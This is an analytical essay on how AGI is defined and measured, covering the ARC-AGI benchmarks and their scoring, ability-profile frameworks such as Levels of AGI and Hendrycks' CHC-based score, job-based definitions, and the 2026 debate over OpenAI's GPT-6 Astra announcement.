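Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a benchmark to go with his definition. In each task, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The ConceptARC puzzles, which ARC inspired, have the same format. In one ARC task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The tasks assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children acquire very early. Each task has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next.

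ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on similar puzzles was inflating scores on both tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

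In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and must work out even the goal. In one game, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player must use them to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed both effects by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan, and scored 0% on the game.

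The scoring rule counts the model's actions in the game, not its reasoning between them. For each level the model completes, the rule divides the human baseline, a typical number of human actions, by the model's number of actions and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15.

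Suppose a model playing a five-level game matches the baseline on level one, takes twice as many actions on level two and four times as many on level three, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25)/15, or about 11%, although it finished three levels. A score of 11% therefore does not mean that a model solved 11% of the games. Scores below 1% are still very poor, because a model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%, and the first level is meant to be easy.

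### The human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants received no instructions, and each played a given game only once. Ten people tried each game, usually for no more than 20 minutes, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten completed.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

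The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if an even number did). Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline on a hard level may describe an unusually able or persistent group. A model that matches it is doing better than a typical member of the public, since some people never finished. The foundation also selected games that people could solve, without requiring that any machine could, so the large gap between people and machines at launch was partly a result of the design.

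### From under 1% to 100%

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on that test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster, from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
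| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

For November, ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, without naming the harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares GPT-6 Astra's actions with people's. In a run that scored 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept compact notes in its own notation on object positions, inferred rules and planned moves. Once a model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they solved.

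This is strong evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar games from very little play. It is weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, because his formula also divides by what a system knew before it started, and counting actions leaves out everything a model learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of prior training by making the games unlike existing ones and keeping most of them private, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize does not report how much such practice Astra had.

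### The model or the whole system

On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory. OpenAI had argued for these features that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both features on.

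TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, far above its best score on the standard harness. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the conversation. ARC Prize did not test these two features separately.

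This does not mean that the adapter solved the games. It provides a general kind of memory that is useful for any long task. Some other harnesses contain strategies that people have worked out, so high scores with them partly measure the researchers' intelligence. With one such harness, built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

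People also remember their earlier reasoning when they make their next move, so it is fairer to compare a model with the human baseline when the model uses the adapter. Nobody has measured how people would do if they remembered only their own notes between moves, but they would probably need more actions too. Astra's 62.7% therefore does not show that it learns less efficiently than people do under the same conditions.

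ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness. The harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. To score well with the standard harness, a model must also judge which information it will need later, which is a useful ability that matters less with the adapter.

Every score depends on the harness as well as the model, because even the standard harness reflects someone's decision about what a model may remember. This supports Bennett's point that software cannot be judged apart from what surrounds it. The 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra with its memory features, which is the system to consider when asking what a machine can do. It would mislead only if taken as a measure of what the network can do without those features.

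### Cost and energy

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games, or about $12.78 per game before bonuses. By this comparison, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as a person.

ARC Prize also estimates the energy used by a participant's brain. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in 90 minutes. That much electricity costs about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price per game is about half a million times that. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in energy use, because the price of running a model also covers chips, buildings and profit, while the estimate for the brain covers only electricity. A proper comparison would require the amount of electricity Astra used, which ARC Prize does not give.

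The energy a machine uses does not affect its ARC-AGI-3 score. Chollet mentions that a measure of intelligence could include energy use, while Bennett makes it part of his definition. A machine could therefore match people by Chollet's measure and fall far short by Bennett's.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of skills, in games with fixed rules and definite goals. An AGI by this definition should do well on it, but so could a system that can't learn to run a business or comfort a child.

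Some people will see this as moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who has to learn the game using general abilities, but not in a machine that people have built to play it. His answer works well for chess but less well for ARC-AGI-3, which he helped design to test learning itself. Anyone who accepts his definition should regard Astra's result as substantial evidence of progress towards AGI, as ARC Prize does.

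ARC Prize kept the same standard after Astra's success. It says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and *ARC-AGI-3* had said that new versions would be necessary as AI improved. In December 2024 Chollet had proposed a more general criterion, which Chollet and colleagues quote: AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, each benchmark is one attempt to find such tasks, and a perfect score means only that people have to look for others.

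The charge is stronger against Chollet's original claims for ARC. In 2019 he suggested that a system that matched human performance on it could do nearly as wide a range of things as people can, though he called this highly speculative. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Even allowing for the harness, the first two tests were evidently poorer guides to general ability than he had hoped. Replacing them was the right response, but the need to do so is also a reason to expect less from the next test, whatever its result.

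Chollet's newer criterion has problems too. Failing to find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI does not prove that none exists, and he does not say how long people should keep looking. Some tasks, like French's questions about names for teddy bears, may be easy for people only because they have human bodies and upbringings. A machine could always fail such tasks and still learn almost everything else efficiently.

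ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so failing such a test would not count against a machine being AGI by Chollet's criterion. Treating the failure as evidence against AGI would be moving the goalposts.

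## AGI as a match for the range of human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. Other definitions of AGI require a machine to match people across many abilities, such as memory, vision and mathematics. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have proposed several definitions and tests.

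### Levels of AGI

In "Levels of AGI" (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed replacing a single threshold with a scale that has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
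|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

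Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, so an AGI does not have to think as people do or be conscious. It does not need to do physical tasks, but it must do some metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if the law or public opinion keeps anyone from using it.

A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. This is a high standard, because no one person is as good as a typical lawyer at law, a typical chemist at chemistry and a typical translator at Finnish. Morris and colleagues thought this level came closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines AGI this way.

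*Levels of AGI* does not settle which tasks count or how many a system has to pass. It expects the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A system that reaches the median on 92 of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if the required share is 90%, but only an Emerging AGI if it is 95%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. They also proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

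### A score based on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the variety and the quality of its cognitive abilities. Its list of specific abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow.

The theory comes from factor analysis, which infers hidden abilities from the correlations between test scores, as Kearns did with models. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, and explained this by a single general ability, g. But some tests correlate more closely than g alone would predict. If vocabulary scores correlated at 0.7 with general knowledge scores but only 0.3 with scores for mentally rotating shapes, psychologists would suspect that the first two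 tests share a narrower ability.

Decades of such studies produced a list of 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and based ten machine domains on the rest. Each domain is worth ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer questions on science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
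| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
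| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Some accounts give GPT-5 a total of 58. It got full marks in mathematics but could not store new experiences from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged".

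Hendrycks and colleagues say a total of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so a well-educated adult who has forgotten her calculus would score lower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying the people to compare machines with, but criticizes it for leaving unclear whether doing the tasks when prompted is enough.

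In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published one for a 2026 model. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if its harness lets it work as an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues might not count all of that improvement. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength hides a weakness, as when a developer puts a long record of earlier work into a model's prompt because the model cannot store it. They argue that relying on such long prompts takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks.

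### The problem with averages

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 810/10 = 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0. The system looks close to general intelligence by the arithmetic mean but appears to have none by the geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average but admit that it can mislead. They compare a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term storage to a person with amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

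Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one domain should not make up for failure in another. He uses the generalised mean, where each score s is between 0 and 1:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more. At 0, M(p) is the formula's limit, the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati averages M(p) over the range of p from −1 to 1.

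| p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

The five values in the table are enough to approximate GPT-5's result. With the two end values given half weight, the estimate is (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 24.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because one of its scores is 0. It is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, so that the formula still works when p is 0 or negative. He considered this number too small to affect the scores, but the result depends heavily on it. If he had used one hundredth, a level of ability that no memory test could distinguish from one millionth, GPT-5's overall score would have been about 36%.

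Fourati also imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0 to 30%. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but it would score about 55% on his measure. GPT-5's 24% on that measure is therefore mostly due to its zero in memory storage.

That zero depends in turn on how the domains are divided. The list of 16 human abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains. GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 on a combined domain. With nine equally weighted domains, its ordinary average would have been 61% instead of 57%, and its geometric mean would have been about 54% instead of 0.

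Fourati divides the abilities more finely, taking the geometric mean of the separate skills within each domain. GPT-5's auditory score then falls from 60% to nearly zero, which he sees as a sign that the published scores are inflated. But with fine enough divisions, almost everyone would have a zero somewhere. A deaf woman with full marks in the other nine domains would have a geometric mean of 0, and it would be absurd to conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Fourati is right that some weaknesses are crippling, but to identify them, researchers have to find out what each weakness prevents a system from doing. They cannot learn that from a formula that treats hearing and memory alike.

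He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentage of grid puzzles a model solves isn't comparable to the percentage of a human profile it matches. For example, a model could solve every puzzle without being able to hear.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, whose group at Google DeepMind included Morris and Legg, proposed a profile without a total in March 2026. They chose their faculties from research in psychology and neuroscience, including brain imaging and studies of patients, so their list depends less on factor analysis. Eight are basic:

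- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

Their protocol has three stages:

1. Researchers test a system on a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent group checks the tasks and results.
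2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, researchers calculate the percentage of these people whom the system outperforms.

The second stage addresses the lack of robust comparisons with people, which Burnell and colleagues criticize in earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

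They regard a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. By that standard, most people have at least one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed the usual bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would be. A machine that beats the median in every faculty is therefore more evenly capable than the great majority of people in the sample. A machine that falls below it in one or more may still be as capable as a typical person.

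The averaging problem also arises within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues count both knowledge of facts and recall of particular events as memory. A model that knows far more facts than most people but cannot recall yesterday's conversation could score above the median, depending on how researchers combine the two. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. This would expose the model's inability to recall events, but one badly designed set of tests could give an otherwise excellent system a low score.

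Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, so a model that wrote notes after each conversation and read them before the next could earn credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion. It seems fairer to ask the system about last month's conversation and mark the answer. If notes fail on long tasks, a long enough test will show it.

The framework has not yet produced a score for any real model, and the profiles in the paper describe invented systems. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties they thought most lacked good tests.

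### Human factors and machines

Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, not how any one mind is organised. If everybody remembered yesterday equally well, tests of that ability would show no differences and the analysis would not find it, even though anyone who lost it would be severely impaired. A machine may also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people.

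Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models like people taking a set of tests and looked for factors in their scores. Many scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five benchmarks he chose. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with 40% to 60% in people. Progress over time explains some of this, since newer models tend to be better at everything, but the figure was still 77% when Krakauer removed the effect of release date.

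A strong general factor means that models that beat their rivals on one of the five benchmarks usually beat them on the others. It does not show that the models had a broad range of abilities, because the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and none of them tests hearing or memory from one day to the next. All the models could still be hopeless at something the tests leave out, as GPT-5 was at storing new memories. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, whereas people who argue about AGI usually care about the number of abilities.

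His results also give some reason to doubt that human categories suit machines. GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, would both count as mathematics in a human profile. But after Krakauer subtracted the general factor, GSM8K scores correlated with scores on HumanEval, a programming test, while MATH scores correlated with those on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. These groupings rest on only 19 models and on the tenth of the variation that the general factor did not explain, and they were not stable. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.13 among those released in the following six months.

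Krakauer makes too much of the correlations that remained after he removed the general factor. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as evidence of specialised abilities hidden beneath the factor. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the average to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The general factor's share of the variation seems to have fallen from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later figure comes from four models, as he acknowledges.

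### Human tests and machines

Tests designed for people can also measure something different in a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers. Speed is the clearest case, because how fast a person copies a passage depends on her brain and hands, while a model's speed depends partly on the chips it runs on. Its speed score could therefore rise if its owner buys better hardware. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties partly for this reason, and suggest measuring it separately.

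A person who hears a list of numbers and has to reverse it must hold the numbers in working memory, whereas an LLM can look back at the list in its input at every step. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, although people with good working memory tend to reason well too. Performance on the same task may therefore be a much weaker guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's.

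Defenders of these frameworks accept some of these objections. Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point. They expect that some human abilities will not matter for machines and that machines will have some abilities people lack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, so that testers can use the best questions available and reword them to catch memorised answers. They also admit that their equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

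A list of human abilities can also be a useful checklist even if machines do not share the human factors. A system that cannot recall what a user told it yesterday fails at something people do every day, and we can see that without a theory of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly write that lagging behind people in any one faculty would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

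Passing is harder to interpret, because psychologists' knowledge of how such tests relate to other abilities comes from studying people. A machine's perfect profile is therefore evidence mainly about the tasks in it. Morris and colleagues proposed continually adding new tasks to address this. A system that kept passing nearly all of them would count as general for practical purposes, because any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter.

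Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects performance on practical tasks. Researchers could give several systems the ten sets of tests and a range of real jobs, then check whether each system's profile predicts which jobs it does badly.

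## AGI as the ability to do human work

A profile of abilities is an indirect guide to whether a machine could replace a paralegal or a hotel manager. Other definitions of AGI refer directly to jobs, which makes them sound more practical. They still don't specify which jobs count, how many a machine must do, how much help it may have or what it may cost.

### The employment test and the coffee test

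In a 2005 proposal quoted by the Foresight Institute, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson's sample of jobs included paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, and asked what else his colleagues thought human-level AI meant.

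No single human does every job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) favours Nilsson's test and suggests setting a vocational exam for each job, but admits this is a little unfair, because probably nobody could pass a long list of such exams. It defends the idea by arguing that an unusually skilled person might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training for each, and that a general intelligence with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster.

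The result also depends on how people classify the jobs. Of the 22 that the Foresight Institute reproduces, eight are mostly manual by a rough count, such as washing dishes and packing boxes, so software without a robot body could do at most 14, or 64%. Another four, including security guard and tour guide, usually require someone to be there in person. If those are excluded too, the maximum falls to ten, or 45%.

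A thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could pass the employment test without any of them being general. Nilsson instead wanted AI researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of thousands of jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues quote this argument in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) and adopt his goal for their own field. An employer might not care about the difference until a new kind of job appeared, which only an educable system could learn.

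The coffee test requires only one chore. According to MIRI, it goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Goertzel and colleagues later made this a test of AGI, in which the robot has to find the coffee and the machine in an average American house and work out what the buttons do. They did not say in how many houses it must succeed, or how quickly.

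Passing a test based on a single chore is not very informative, because developers can prepare a machine for that chore. MIRI's article points out that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built one using "cheats" such as mapping almost every road in advance. A company could likewise train a coffee robot in thousands of kitchens. Failing the test is not very informative either, since an LLM without a robot body fails it however well it thinks.

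### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Each part of this definition can be read leniently or strictly.

| Phrase | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous | Completes a task that a person sets and checks | Works for months with no more supervision than an employee |
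| Outperform | Does better work, whatever it costs | Does better work for the same money or less |
| Humans | Average adults | People who do the job for a living |
| Most | More than half | Nearly all |
| Economically valuable work | Paid work at a computer | All paid work, including manual work |

Todd reads OpenAI's definition strictly, as requiring that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Fortune (2025) paraphrases it more leniently, as doing most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI's charter does not contain the word "cognitive", and adding it excludes physical jobs such as dishwashing and roofing.

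Even "more than half" is ambiguous. Imagine a town with 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $120,000. A machine that outperforms only the programmers can do the work of 40% of the workers, but that work earns 73% of the wages ($4.8 million out of $6.6 million). The machine does most of the town's economically valuable work if value means pay, but not if every worker counts equally.

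Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, makes a related objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A machine could therefore start or stop counting as AGI without changing. For example, if machines made translation almost free, translation would make up a smaller share of economic value, and a machine that excelled at it would do a smaller share of valuable work. Fixing the list of jobs and wages at a particular date would solve this problem, but the charter does not do so.

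### A definition worth billions

This vagueness became a commercial problem in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. According to Fortune, only OpenAI could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

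In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison cites The Information, which based its report on documents that OpenAI gave investors. This standard is easier to check than the charter's definition, but profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed a few bestselling drugs might qualify, while a general one might not if competitors drove its price down to the cost of running it.

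OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what definition the panel would use. The Decoder points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

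In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they changed the contract so that the payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's statement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

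While the clause was in force, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have had financial consequences, and from October 2025 outside experts would have had to confirm it. By September 2026, OpenAI could announce AGI without those consequences and without outside confirmation.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a briefing, Greg Brockman suggested that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to around this model (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

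*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) fairly describes this as a historical claim, which is different from saying that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed.

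A few days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year. He has an obvious interest in the matter, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to want evidence other than his word.

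Because neither man had named a definition, test or threshold, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. One was a set of ten tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who had drawn them up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus cited them in his reply to Huang. In brief, they are:

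- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
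- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Three of the ten tasks are at the level of major prizes, so a system that did all the others would score only seven. To reach eight, it would have to do something that almost no human professional ever does. This makes the list stricter than the charter, though it is more lenient in leaving out manual work.

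Astra has partly shown the last ability on the list. OpenAI used it to formalise and check a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. However, a stronger internal model had found the proof, and the AGI Society points out that Astra cannot necessarily do everything that several systems can do together.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right. A few such failures would mean that Astra does not match every human ability, but it could still meet the charter's standard, which requires only "most" work.

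### How well Astra does at work

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares OpenAI's announcement with the charter's definition. Judging OpenAI by its own standard is fair, and the company has published some relevant results. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which both test AI agents on practical work.

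These scores don't measure how much better Astra is at mathematics than at office work, because each benchmark's makers chose its difficulty. Nor does 41.4% mean that Astra can do 41.4% of jobs. The charter compares machines with people, but there is no score here for skilled workers doing the same tasks with the same tools. Astra would be ahead of workers who scored 35% and far behind workers who scored 95%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

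The scores suggest that Astra often needs someone to check its work. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks in a row, and Astra has a 59.3% chance of getting each one right. If the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, it will complete the job correctly only about 0.5% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need about a 99% chance of getting each task right. An agent that corrects its own mistakes would do better than this, but longer jobs would be harder.

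OpenAI also demonstrated Astra formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. Fried comments that it remains to be seen how well the model does these tasks in the real world without critical errors. A company chooses demonstrations that work. Drafting one return is also a small part of an accountant's job, which includes finding out what the client forgot to mention.

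Research is a harder test of autonomy, because nobody can specify the answer in advance. In early 2026, before Astra, Todd thought AI was still weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company. A few months later, one of OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's conjecture. The disproof was novel research, although people had chosen the problem.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they intend to define what that means when the time comes. If they choose the standard after building the machine, they could pick one it already meets, so success would be weak evidence.

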